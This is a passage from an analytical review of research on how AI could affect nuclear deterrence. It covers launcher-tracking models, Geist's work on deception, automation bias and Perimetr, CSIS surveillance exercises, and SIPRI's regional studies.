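RAND had already modeled attacks on mobile launchers, in unpublished research by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers that Geist and Lohn summarize. The model accounts for limits on sensors and image processing, the speed of the weapons and the distance at which they destroy a launcher. A Trident missile from a submarine takes about ten minutes to arrive, so an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone. An attack with nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads. If the flight lasts only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use those is much easier to believe.

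A simple calculation shows why time matters so much. It is an illustration and not RAND's model. A launcher moving at speed *v* can, after time *t*, be anywhere in a circle of radius *v* × *t* around the place where a sensor last fixed its position. If each weapon destroys launchers within a distance *r*, the attacker needs at least this many weapons, comparing areas alone:

number of weapons ≥ (*v* × *t* / *r*)²

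At 40 kilometers an hour, a launcher can get 6.7 kilometers away in ten minutes. If each weapon has a radius of 4 kilometers, the formula gives 2.8, so the attacker needs at least three weapons. After 30 minutes the launcher can be 20 kilometers away, and the minimum is 25. The last column of the table assumes instead that the launcher can only go forward or back along a single road.

| Minutes since last fix | Farthest distance of launcher (km) | Minimum weapons, any direction | Minimum weapons, single road |
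|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 12 | 4 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 25 | 5 |
| 40 | 26.7 | 45 | 7 |

Larger warheads do little to make up for delay, because the distance at which a given blast pressure occurs grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. If the delay triples from 10 to 30 minutes, the attacker would need weapons with three times the radius, and therefore about 27 times the yield, to keep the number of weapons at three. Saving those 20 minutes helps the attacker far more than switching from a W76 to a W88, which has less than five times the yield.

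The figures for travel in any direction are too low, because smaller circles cannot cover a larger one without overlapping. After a ten-minute delay, the attacker would need six weapons, not three, to leave no gap, and after 30 minutes, more than 30. But launchers have to keep to suitable roads, so on most terrain the number lies between the last two columns. Knowing the road network well helps the attacker more as the delay grows.

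Marzolf did a similar calculation for a small jet-powered missile that would search for a launcher by itself, using a laser sensor and target recognition software. If the launcher flees at 20 miles an hour, the search area grows from 35 square miles after 10 minutes to 140 after 20. The study gives 707 square miles after 30 minutes, but that must be a slip, since 707 is the area for a launcher moving at 30 miles an hour. At 20 miles an hour, the launcher can have gone 10 miles, which makes the area about 314 square miles. Each missile can search about 25 square miles, so 13 would be enough, rather than the 29 in the study. The launcher also keeps moving during the search, so a number that was enough when the missiles arrived may soon be too small.

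AI can shorten only part of the delay. Suppose that software and analysts need 20 minutes to find the launcher in the data, leaders and planners need ten to order the strike, and the weapon flies for ten. The launcher then has 40 minutes to move, and the attacker needs at least 45 weapons if it can go in any direction. If AI cuts the processing to one minute, the minimum falls to 13 weapons, still far too many for an attack on a hundred launchers. To need only four, the attacker would also have to eliminate the ten minutes of deliberation or fire from close enough to cut the flight to about a minute. Sometimes there may be even less time. In January 2018, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, the US general Paul Selva told reporters that the United States would have less than 15 minutes of warning before a North Korean launch.

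The attacker can also keep updating the weapon on the launcher's position during the flight, so that only the launcher's movement since the last update matters. *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), an earlier RAND study for the US Air Force, proposed doing this against Chinese launchers. Radar on satellites or stealthy drones would monitor the roads, and software would discard every vehicle that did not have a launcher's dimensions. Human controllers would examine the remaining images and order an aircraft outside Chinese airspace to fire a missile at eight times the speed of sound. The radar would guide the missile toward the moving launcher, and near the end of the flight the missile would release four small weapons to search for the launcher on their own. Driving away during the flight would then not protect the launcher, provided that the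 radar never lost track of it. Vick and colleagues acknowledged that China had millions of civilian vehicles that could confuse the radar.

### Keeping weapons at a distance

Geist and Lohn concluded from the launcher model that, even with sophisticated AI, an attacker would have to place its weapons very near the launchers and would have only minutes to strike. Moving such weapons near a country's borders would alarm its leaders, who might feel they had to use their missiles or lose them. But rivals could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of the launchers, and they could verify the agreement. Participants at the second workshop had similarly said that controlling AI might be difficult but that states could monitor the aircraft and satellites carrying the sensors.

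Keeping missiles out of a zone around a rival's launchers is a sensible idea, but harder to carry out than it sounds. An ordinary cruise missile flies about 15 kilometers a minute, so it must start within about 45 kilometers of its target to arrive within three minutes. For launchers deep inside Russia or China, that means a stealthy bomber or drone already in the country, which a rule about foreign bases would not stop. The weapon that Vick and colleagues imagined would cover roughly 1,400 kilometers in ten minutes. A zone wide enough to exclude it could include American bases in Japan and South Korea, which the United States keeps for other reasons. Submarines are also a problem, because no navy will let a rival verify where its submarines are.

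### Whether belief is enough

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking launchers can be destabilizing even if it does not work, because rivals need only think it might work. They also suggest that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that works. Their argument involves both the defender's fear that the system works and the attacker's confidence that it does, and the case for the defender's fear is stronger.

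Geist and Lohn cite missile defense as evidence that fear alone can drive a government, since it fed an arms race even where the technology was not viable. They also cite Russia, which planned around 2000 to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It then invested in the Sarmat, a new heavy silo-based missile, apparently because its leaders had begun to doubt that mobile launchers would survive. Silo-based missiles make most sense for a country that intends to launch while an attack is under way. Russia also developed Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a very large warhead, which it revealed in November 2015. These choices fit the claim, but Russia was also worried about American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons, so the decisions are not good evidence about AI by itself.

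*Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Long and Green, argues that retaliatory forces in the Cold War were far more vulnerable than most analysts thought. This supports the importance of belief, because a state cannot fear a threat it does not know about. It also means that fear does not always come before the technology, although the Alarmists' argument might suggest that it does.

The claim is weaker for the attacker. A leader who knows that a system finds nearly every launcher also knows that the rest can still destroy cities. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that so much could go wrong in such a strike that an attacker would probably hesitate. A nearly effective system is therefore dangerous mainly when its owner overestimates it.

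Horowitz describes a common life cycle in which people first trust a new technology too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as its performance warrants. In the first stage, a government might take risks in a crisis because it overestimates what its surveillance can detect. He admits that the model is notional and that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through this cycle.

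Evidence against the claim is harder to identify, because analysts can read almost any new missile as a sign of fear. The claim would look doubtful if states that learned of better tracking mostly improved their concealment and left their alert levels alone, since concealment makes nobody more likely to fire first. Good evidence for it would be a government's own records linking a change to launch on warning with fear of AI tracking. Horowitz writes that states have only just begun to bring AI into nuclear forces, so there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical judgment. He does make a testable prediction that states with little confidence in their second-strike capability, perhaps North Korea or Pakistan, will be more tempted by risky automation than states with a lot. For now, the argument from belief is plausible about arms races and launch on warning, but mostly speculative about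 deliberate attack.

### Stabilizing effects

Geist and Lohn thought AI might also reduce the danger. More reliable warning systems would make leaders less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack, as nearly happened in 1983. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare a surprise attack in secret. It would also reassure allies, so the United States might need fewer weapons to convince them that it would protect them. A smaller American arsenal would worry rivals less.

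They attach demanding conditions to this last chain of effects. All the states involved must have equally good intelligence, none can be planning to attack, and officials must have good reason to trust their systems. Equal intelligence is the hardest to meet. The fear for mobile launchers arises because one side can see more than the other, and that side has little reason to share what it sees.

AI could help inspectors check compliance with arms control treaties. One group at the third workshop went further and proposed that a future system might itself serve as the treaty regime, monitoring the parties and ruling on violations without human input. Geist and Lohn also consider sharing with a rival the software that advises a country's leaders on escalation, so that the rival would know what would provoke them. They note the drawback that the rival could then go as far as possible without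 provoking those leaders.

The workshop participants agreed that the riskiest time comes just after AI makes something new possible, when mistakes and misunderstandings are most likely. Systems introduced in peacetime have time to become more reliable, and people have time to learn their faults. Eventually the systems might make fewer errors than people do. Distrusting good software can also do harm, as Horowitz points out, because officials may fail to use it when it could have exposed a false warning.

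### Geist's later work on deception

Geist developed the Subversionist position into a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, which argues that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if it never makes retaliatory forces vulnerable. Geist challenges an old military hope of seeing everything on the battlefield. A review of the book in *Insight Turkey* traces this hope from SAGE, an American air defense network of the 1950s, to the confidence that followed the Gulf War of 1991. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the surface of the earth. That period has ended, and no armed force has shown that it can do this.

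Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains Geist's two reasons for thinking such hopes will keep failing. The simpler one is that data may be wrong, because an agent planted it or a sensor is faulty. An analyst needs a theory of what is reliable to decide which data to ignore, and more data cannot supply that theory because it may be unreliable too. Geist made the same point in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, reproduced in KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear* (2023), saying that a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you do not have.

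His other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much calculation a problem requires as it grows. If a sensor sees 20 similar trucks on a road network and later sees 20 again, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways (20 × 19 × 18 and so on) to match the first set with the second. Computers can find the best match between two such sets without trying every possibility. But when they have to match three or more sets together, and the likelihood of each track depends on all the sightings in it, nobody knows a method that always finds the best answer quickly. More sensors rule out some mistaken tracks, but they also make the calculation bigger, and an attacker can't use an answer that arrives after the launchers have moved.

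Lin admires the book but sees two ways around this obstacle. Such results describe the worst case, and real battlefields may usually be easier. An attacker may also not need the best answer, since a nearly best one often takes far less calculation. Both objections are strong. Long and Green's account of Soviet launchers, which followed fixed routines on limited roads, describes a problem far from the worst case. But the hider can deliberately make the matching harder by sending out many identical trucks and letting them cross paths under trees or in tunnels, so the argument from complexity depends a good deal on the argument from deception.

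The book is most original on deception. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", which use AI to confuse an enemy's sensors and the people who rely on them. According to Insight Turkey, they would include faked images, imitation radio signals, physical objects that trick recognition software, and false information fed to the enemy as events unfold. The purpose is to leave the enemy with several explanations that all fit what it sees. A missile force, for example, might send out a dozen convoys that all look, sound and communicate like the real one. Geist expects states to seek safety by "impairing their adversaries' situational awareness", and he thinks the methods that could find hidden submarines are also the best for defeating the search.

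Lin agrees that no state would do nothing while a rival learned to find its weapons. He adds that the defender has an advantage, because it knows its own launchers best and can test decoys and other countermeasures against simulated attacks. The attacker must plan without knowing how the defender will respond. The defender does know its launchers best, but it knows the attacker's sensors no better than the attacker knows the decoys, so its simulations depend on guesses about the real attack. The attacker's disadvantage is still more serious, because it could lose a city if it makes a mistake, while the defender can lose some launchers and still retaliate.

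Geist has called his outlook "tempered optimism", which is mostly justified for second-strike capability. But deception can also threaten warning systems. In the interview on KBIA, Geist described a president who mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate until it is too late. He said this was one of the few ways a nuclear war might be winnable. He thought a third party would still struggle, at least for the time being, to convince the United States and Russia that each was attacking the other, because of the way they confirm an attack. The reviewer for Insight Turkey praised the book but found that Geist wrote little about non-Western views or regions such as South Asia, and offered no specific policies for crises or arms control. The omission of South Asia matters because a poorer nuclear state may not be able to afford deception on the scale he imagines.

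### What AI has overtaken since

Geist and Lohn report that in 2017 the Complacents thought another AI winter (a period when money and interest dry up) was likely, and a few participants expected progress to level off once existing techniques matured. Neither has happened. Geist and Lohn themselves thought steady progress most plausible and wrote that the result by 2040 could be astonishing. Progress has continued as they expected, but it came much sooner.

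Like other AI researchers at the time, the workshops' AI specialists were too cautious in their forecasts. Horowitz cites a survey from the same year by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the average AI researcher expected software to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. It took about nine years, and by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Geist and Lohn described DeepMind's work on StarCraft, a computer game of war and logistics, as a step toward machines that might play parts of military wargames better than people by 2040. DeepMind's system reached the game's top league in 2019. Researchers now run general-purpose language models through simulated nuclear crises, according to *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British institute RUSI, but this does not mean that the models play them well.

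Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside, treating it as a case in which nuclear policy hardly mattered. That decision also looks worse now. By 2025, Lonergan reports, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang were arguing that a state with superintelligent AI might gain an opportunity for a disarming strike. That possibility makes nuclear policy important both before and during superintelligence's arrival.

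Several AI researchers at the second workshop thought that hardware might become the limit on progress, and that states might be able to control AI through the few factories that made the necessary chips. Many participants doubted this idea, but it has turned out better than they expected. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions rely on the same scarcity, although they are one state denying technology to another rather than the arms control that the participants had in mind.

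The parts of the study that depend on movement and distance have dated least, because better AI does not make a Trident missile fly faster. The evidence on fooling recognition software is more dated, since all of it comes from 2017 or earlier. Newer systems can consider an object's surroundings as well as its appearance, so they might still identify a launcher painted to fool them if it stopped beside a missile crew's fuel tanker. But generative AI has also made convincing fakes much cheaper to produce, and in 2023 Geist considered this the most worrying development.

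Faster progress also weakens one of the study's reassurances. Participants expected the dangerous period after each new capability to pass as people learned what the software could and could not do. AI companies now replace their leading models within months, while armed forces take years to test and adopt a system. An officer may have just learned one model's faults when the next arrives with different ones, and a rival judging the threat from outside will know even less.

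## Two US studies of autonomy and surveillance in a crisis, 2019 and 2020

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) looks throughout a nuclear force for places where an officer may trust a machine too much and launch because of its mistake, or trust it too little and ignore a real warning. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, Paul Scharre works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, and Alexander Velez-Green is a defense analyst. They discussed a draft at a workshop in January 2018, but the argument is their own and draws on historical cases and earlier research. They mostly use "automation" to mean software that follows rules written by people, like an airliner's autopilot. They thought machine learning was too immature for nuclear operations and expected cautious bureaucracies to adopt it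 late.

They separately examine early warning and command, uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, and conventional autonomous systems, because the effect of automation depends on the job it does.

### Early warning and automation bias

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet watch officer during the false alarm of 1983, when the satellite warning system Oko reported five American intercontinental missiles on their way. The system gave the report its highest confidence rating, a siren sounded, and a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike". Petrov later said that he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

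Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when there is evidence that it is wrong. Petrov resisted it, but the crews of American Patriot air defense batteries succumbed to it in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War. The crews had the final say on whether to fire, but they believed incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight simulators, people using very good but imperfect automation missed problems that it did not flag, and followed it when their training suggested that it was wrong. A pledge to keep humans in control of a launch is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the people in control may still defer to a faulty machine.

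Horowitz and colleagues think the design of the display matters. The satellites had detected flashes of light, but the screen showed Petrov a missile strike. A screen that showed only flashes would have left him to interpret them. Interpreting them takes longer, though, and a warning officer may have only minutes.

How far a government should trust an alarm also depends on what it loses by waiting. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, makes the point. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *F* the harm done by launching at a false alarm, and *M* the extra harm suffered by waiting when the attack is real. A government that wants to minimize the expected harm launches only if

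*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A state that can still retaliate after an attack loses little by waiting. If it considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as waiting during a real attack, it should launch only when it is more than 91% sure the attack is real. A state that expects to lose its whole arsenal might consider the two errors equally bad, which lowers the threshold to 50%, the same probability Petrov gave that the attack was real. Horowitz and colleagues report a difference of this kind between the United States, whose officials worry most about false alarms, and China, whose officials worry more about missing a real attack.

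### Computer advice to leaders

Soviet leaders also had a KGB computer program, VRYAN, to help them judge whether to strike first. It compared the strength of the two superpowers and was supposed to warn when only a preemptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that fitted what the leaders already believed about American intentions, so the program's numbers reflected the leaders' own fears. Many of these leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made the numbers more persuasive. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983, Moscow allegedly put some forces on higher alert because it feared the exercise was cover for an attack.

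Horowitz and colleagues argue that machine learning would not remove the difficulty, because nobody has data on what precedes a nuclear surprise attack. Software can learn what is normal and flag what is unusual, but a rival preparing to fire first may look much like one preparing to retaliate, and the decisive evidence may exist only in a leader's mind. Years of accurate peacetime reports could also make officials trust a system that has never faced the situation for which they most need it. This argument holds up well against the far more capable AI of 2026. A current model could read the KGB's reports and might notice, if asked, that they were slanted, but it would still have no examples of the event it had to predict.

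In 2024 Scharre and his colleague Michael Depp argued that AI in nuclear command brings both opportunities and risks. They revisited the article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), writing that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although some work continued, such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. The Pentagon was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in recent operations in Iran. They also saw modest progress toward agreement on human control. The caution that Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expected in 2019 has thus lasted in nuclear command but not in intelligence analysis, where AI would help most in finding another country's launchers.

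### Perimetr, the nuclear torpedo and armed drones

The main theoretical claim of *A Stable Nuclear Future*, which Horowitz repeated in 2026, is that states unsure of their second-strike capability have the most reason to accept risky automation. A state confident it can retaliate gains little from a faster or more independent machine, and an accident would still be a disaster. But a state that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in a first strike may decide the risk of an accident is worth taking.

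The Soviet Union's Perimetr system, also known as Dead Hand, is the best-known case. The leadership would have switched it on in a crisis. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure would then have monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would have checked its communications with the General Staff. If no order to stop came within a set period (somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour), launch authority would have passed to duty officers in a bunker. They were to fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos. People would still have decided whether to launch, but they would have been junior officers whom nobody could overrule. Former Soviet officials disagree about how automatic the system was, and some say it never entered service.

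Former Soviet officers explained that Moscow did not tell the Americans about Perimetr because it was meant to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is dead has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning.

Perimetr fits the claim only in part. The Soviet government did fear a surprise attack, but it had thousands of warheads, and it built the system in case it lost its leaders, not its missiles. Perimetr may also have been safer than the alternative, because it waited for nuclear explosions, while a government that launches on warning relies on satellites like the ones that gave Petrov a false alarm. China is a harder case for the claim. For decades it had a small arsenal that an American strike might have destroyed, yet there is no public sign that it built anything similar. Insecurity may lead a state to consider automation, but fear of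 losing control of its own weapons can be a stronger reason to avoid it.

Russia's motive for building its nuclear torpedo, called Status-6 or Poseidon, fits the claim better than the torpedo's technology does. When President Vladimir Putin confirmed its existence in March 2018, he presented it as a response to American missile defenses, which Russian leaders feared might stop any missiles that survived a first strike. One Russian source suggested that the torpedo could use AI to avoid submarine hunters. But the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to follow a simple, fairly direct route, and Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target. They also doubt that it makes Russia much more secure, because a torpedo cannot reach inland targets such as missile fields and command posts.

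The torpedo's slowness is dangerous for reasons that have little to do with AI. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Two governments could agree to stop fighting in that time, but radio works badly under water, so an order to turn back might never reach the torpedo.

Uncrewed aircraft with nuclear weapons could tempt a state that fears a surprise attack, because they can stay in the air longer than crewed ones. Pilots of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours. But a drone on patrol carries its weapon with nobody on board to control it, whereas a missile stays under guard until someone fires it. In 2011 a stealthy American RQ-170 drone crashed in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. The head of the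 US Air Force's nuclear forces said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, whereas a Russian general had said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. This contrast fits the claim that states fearing a surprise attack would find such aircraft more tempting, but a remark about a bomber three decades away is weak evidence.

### Automation as a threat

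A government could also automate its forces to intimidate others. A leader's threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a computer will launch the missiles anyway, the leader's reluctance no longer matters. Horowitz and colleagues compared this to a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel. That tactic works only if the other driver sees that the wheel is gone, and they doubted that automation would work because nobody can see inside a rival's software.

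*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) tested the idea in three experiments, one on British members of Parliament and two on representative samples of the British public. Respondents considered a future Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned NATO countries not to take certain military actions to help Estonia. The researchers randomly varied the warning, which was either vague or an explicit nuclear threat in which either people or an automated system controlled the launch. Respondents then judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and whether they would give in to it.

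Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones and made respondents more willing to give in. All three experiments also produced at least some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than those under human control, but Schwartz and Horowitz describe this evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Automation also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with vague threats, automated ones increased public support for military spending and reduced it for nuclear disarmament. Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while members of Parliament did not.

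In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) stated the result more firmly than in 2025, writing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The cautious 2025 wording is a better guide. Respondents also only had to imagine the automated system, whereas a real Russian government would have to convince NATO that it had one and could not switch it off.

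Even a modest effect complicates the 2019 theory. Russia has a very large arsenal and can retaliate without automation. If automation makes its threats more effective, a secure state has a reason to adopt it too. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had mentioned this possibility but considered it less likely.

### Conventional systems that watch nuclear forces

Horowitz and colleagues were skeptical that conventional drones and satellites, even with AI, would make a disarming strike much more feasible. They thought Lieber and Press assumed that the attacker's sensors would keep working in wartime, as if the strike came without warning rather than during a conventional war in which the other side was already jamming and destroying those sensors. They also doubted that satellite passes every 24 minutes, supplemented by drones, amounted to tracking. They were just as doubtful about using cheap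 underwater drones against missile submarines.

They were more worried about the speed of conventional war. If autonomous weapons fight faster than people can follow, a nuclear state may fear defeat before its leaders understand what is happening. It may then use nuclear weapons early or give field commanders more authority to use them. But software that sorts sensor data quickly could give leaders more time to think, and a clear view of an adversary's forces could reassure them that no surprise attack is coming.

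### Six improvements in surveillance

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington spent two years studying when surveillance of a rival reassures and when it alarms. Its report *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2020), by Rebecca Hersman, Reja Younis and three colleagues, covers about thirty technologies and draws only on public sources. Hersman and colleagues write that governments regarded better warning as almost entirely good during the Cold War. The radars and satellites that provided it watched from outside the rival's territory, detected attacks without trying to predict them, and were used almost only for nuclear purposes. Newer systems often lack all of these reassuring features.

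The study describes what the new technologies improve under six headings.

| Attribute | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage and range | Where a sensor can be and how far it can see | Very high-flying drones that do the work of satellites |
| Speed | Time between a rival's action and a leader learning of it | AI that sorts images and intercepted signals and flags some for analysts |
| Detectability | How easily the rival notices the surveillance | Stealthy drones |
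| Precision | Detail and quality of the information | Radar that measures the speed and direction of moving vehicles |
| Persistence | Ability to watch without gaps | Drones that could stay over one area for more than three weeks |
| Resilience and reliability | Ability to keep working under attack | Drone swarms that reorganize after losses, as 103 small drones showed in a 2016 US test |

These attributes are not equally important to a launcher hunt, although *Under the Nuclear Shadow* does not rank them. Persistence matters most, and resilience matters nearly as much if the rival is shooting at the sensors. AI on its own contributes little to either. In a companion booklet, *Key Takeaways from Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman and colleagues list speed and precision as the main strengths of AI analysis.

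The booklet also sets out eight features that can make a technology dangerous in a crisis. For instance, a sensor may have to enter the rival's territory or networks, may lose its value once the rival discovers it, or may serve both conventional and nuclear missions. Some of these features are hard to separate from the technology's benefits. A sensor that detects a mobile missile leaving its garrison gives the sensor's owner early warning, but also a chance to destroy the missile first.

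### From surveillance to escalation

Hersman and colleagues describe three ways surveillance could escalate a crisis, the most direct of which they call provocation. A drone that enters a country's airspace to look for signs of attack may appear to be looking for targets. North Korea, for example, might treat any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace as a threat to its mobile missiles, whatever the aircraft's mission. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace. The United States reportedly prepared strikes on Iranian military sites, but the president called them off at the last minute. The incident shows how the loss of a drone can lead toward war, but not how nuclear-armed rivals would behave, because Iran had no nuclear weapons.

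Entanglement occurs when a rival cannot tell conventional dangers from nuclear ones. Until the mid-1980s, American early-warning satellites looked only for nuclear missiles, but their successors also support conventional operations. Some Chinese experts have argued that China should consider acting against these satellites in a conventional war so that its conventional missiles can get through to targets in the region. American leaders might conclude that China was blinding them before a nuclear attack. This danger would exist without AI, but AI gives armed forces more uses for the satellites' data, which gives their rivals more reasons to attack the satellites.

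Hersman and colleagues use "information complexity" to mean the difficulty of finding, managing and interpreting a flood of data. Leaders facing it may fail to decide in time or fall back on what they already believe. In one experiment on simulated command tasks, participants who received more relevant information performed no better, and they reported a poorer grasp of the situation and less trust in their teammates. Hersman and colleagues also distinguish technology skeptics, who dismiss what they do not understand, from believers, who accept it too readily and are prone to automation bias. The skeptics reasonably worry that they would have to publicly defend a decision based on a conclusion nobody can explain.

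### What officials allowed in the exercises

The Project on Nuclear Issues, a program at CSIS, ran eight tabletop exercises in 2019 with nearly 150 people, from young researchers and military operators to former senior officials. In the scenario for five of them, China demanded that Taiwan's navy leave the Taiwan Strait as American satellites over the region stopped sending images. In the other three, North Korea had seized an island, taken 50 South Korean marines hostage and moved troops 20 kilometers into the South. In each exercise, a technology team proposed ways to collect more information, and a policy team approved or rejected them.

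The technology teams were repeatedly surprised by the policy teams' caution. Policy teams approved drones in 31 of 50 votes, always with limits on where they could fly, and generally refused to let them enter Chinese or North Korean airspace. They accepted stationary underwater sensors at chokepoints much more readily than autonomous underwater vehicles, which they approved only a third of the time even though the vehicles would have provided more useful information. They cared less about stealth than the technology teams did, and often preferred surveillance that the rival could see, because it also sent a message.

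AI analysis was one of the most popular options. Policy teams approved it in eight of nine votes, compared with 70 of 115 votes (61%) for the other options combined. Their conditions were that operators must already have great confidence in the software, that it must have been tested before the crisis, and that allies should receive the results but not the methods.

These figures are only a rough guide. The Project on Nuclear Issues did not design the exercises to produce reproducible data, and its counts do not always agree. For example, its table lists one approval of crewed stealth aircraft in the North Korean scenario, but its text lists none. Both teams also played as Americans, so the votes show what Americans expected to provoke China or North Korea, and nobody tested whether they were right.

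The refusal to enter hostile airspace still matters for the debate about disarming strikes, because Lieber and Press counted on stealthy drones for part of their coverage of North Korea's roads. If American officials keep those drones out to avoid provoking a war, they lose that coverage just as the launchers leave their garrisons. A president who had already decided to attack would have no reason for such restraint, but would have less intelligence from the preceding days.

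### Does seeing more make leaders safer?

Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the effect of these technologies on a crisis depends mainly on how confident leaders are in their own forces. Leaders who know they can retaliate later can take time to question an alarm, so better information helps them, while frightened leaders may use the same information to launch sooner. Hersman and colleagues put more weight on how the rival interprets the surveillance. They find that surveillance can calm a crisis when it confirms a promise not to attack, reduces the risk of surprise and leaves time for diplomacy. They think openness about nuclear forces makes crises more stable between great powers that can both retaliate. Between unequal powers, such as the United States and North Korea, they think that knowing where the weaker side keeps its missiles gives both sides a reason to fire first.

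Hersman and colleagues' answer is more useful for judging AI because it includes the side being watched. Leaders are safer if they can see whether an attack is under way, but not clearly safer if they can also see where the rival's retaliatory weapons are hidden. Unfortunately, the same satellite that reassures leaders by showing that launchers are still in their garrisons can also help track those launchers if they leave.

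A government can show restraint with a drone by keeping it outside the rival's border, which the rival can confirm by radar. It has no comparable way to show that it is not running launcher-recognition software on its satellite images. The policy teams may have approved AI analysis so readily because it crosses no border and nobody can shoot it down, but for the same reasons a worried rival could never check what the Americans were using it for.

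## SIPRI's study of regional views, 2019 to 2025

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked experts from several rival nuclear states for their own views. The RAND workshops and the two studies that followed were American projects, and in the CSIS exercises Americans had to guess how China and North Korea would react to surveillance. With money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm in May 2018, Beijing in September 2018 and Colombo in February 2019, and another in New York with participants from the different regions. AI specialists met people who worked on nuclear strategy, arms control and regional security.

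Each regional workshop led to an edited volume. Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, contains chapters by 14 experts from Europe, Russia and the United States. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume, published in October 2019, and Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume, published in April 2020. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues published the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, in June 2020. They criticized earlier writing on the subject as abstract and centered on the West, and expected the effects of AI to differ from region to region. In June 2025 SIPRI published *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer.

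The final report covers eight nuclear-armed states and leaves out Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having the weapons. Participants and authors came from 19 places, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia. Nobody came from North Korea, although those who took part repeatedly used it as their example of a state that might take reckless risks. Boulanin and colleagues usually report workshop opinions without names or numbers, so a reader can't tell how many Pakistanis would agree with a view attributed to a Pakistani participant.

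### Where machine learning could enter nuclear forces

Boulanin and colleagues saw great promise for machine learning in early warning and surveillance. A drone could use it on board to recognize objects, or even situations such as unusual troop movements, without sending all its data back to its operators. Machine learning could also find connections across large, varied collections of intelligence and help commanders predict what a rival's nuclear forces were about to do. Prediction is the most doubtful of these uses because, as Horowitz and colleagues argued, nobody has data on what precedes a surprise nuclear attack.

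They expected much less change in nuclear command and control systems, which already rely heavily on automation and could be automated further with ordinary rule-based software. Machine learning is also too opaque for a task where an error could start a nuclear war. Most experts wanted to keep it out, but two Americans, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in August 2019 that the United States needed its own version of the Soviet Dead Hand. Less controversially, machine learning could help detect cyberattacks on the command system, and drones that stay in the air for days could relay messages if satellites failed.

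A ballistic missile already flies by itself after launch, so AI would change how it delivers a warhead only slightly. Several countries were exploring machine learning to steer hypersonic vehicles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. A government can recall a drone, unlike a missile, which gives leaders more time to change their minds.

The discussion of air and missile defense is the most relevant to finding launchers. Air defenses have used automatic target recognition since the 1970s, but progress was slow because engineers had to supply examples of each target in every kind of weather and against every background. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, can learn the distinguishing features on its own. Generative adversarial networks can also produce artificial images for training. An attacker will never have many photographs of a rival's launchers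 in their wartime hiding places, so it might train its software on artificial ones. But those images would reflect the attacker's assumptions about how launchers are hidden, and the software could fail if crews hid them differently.

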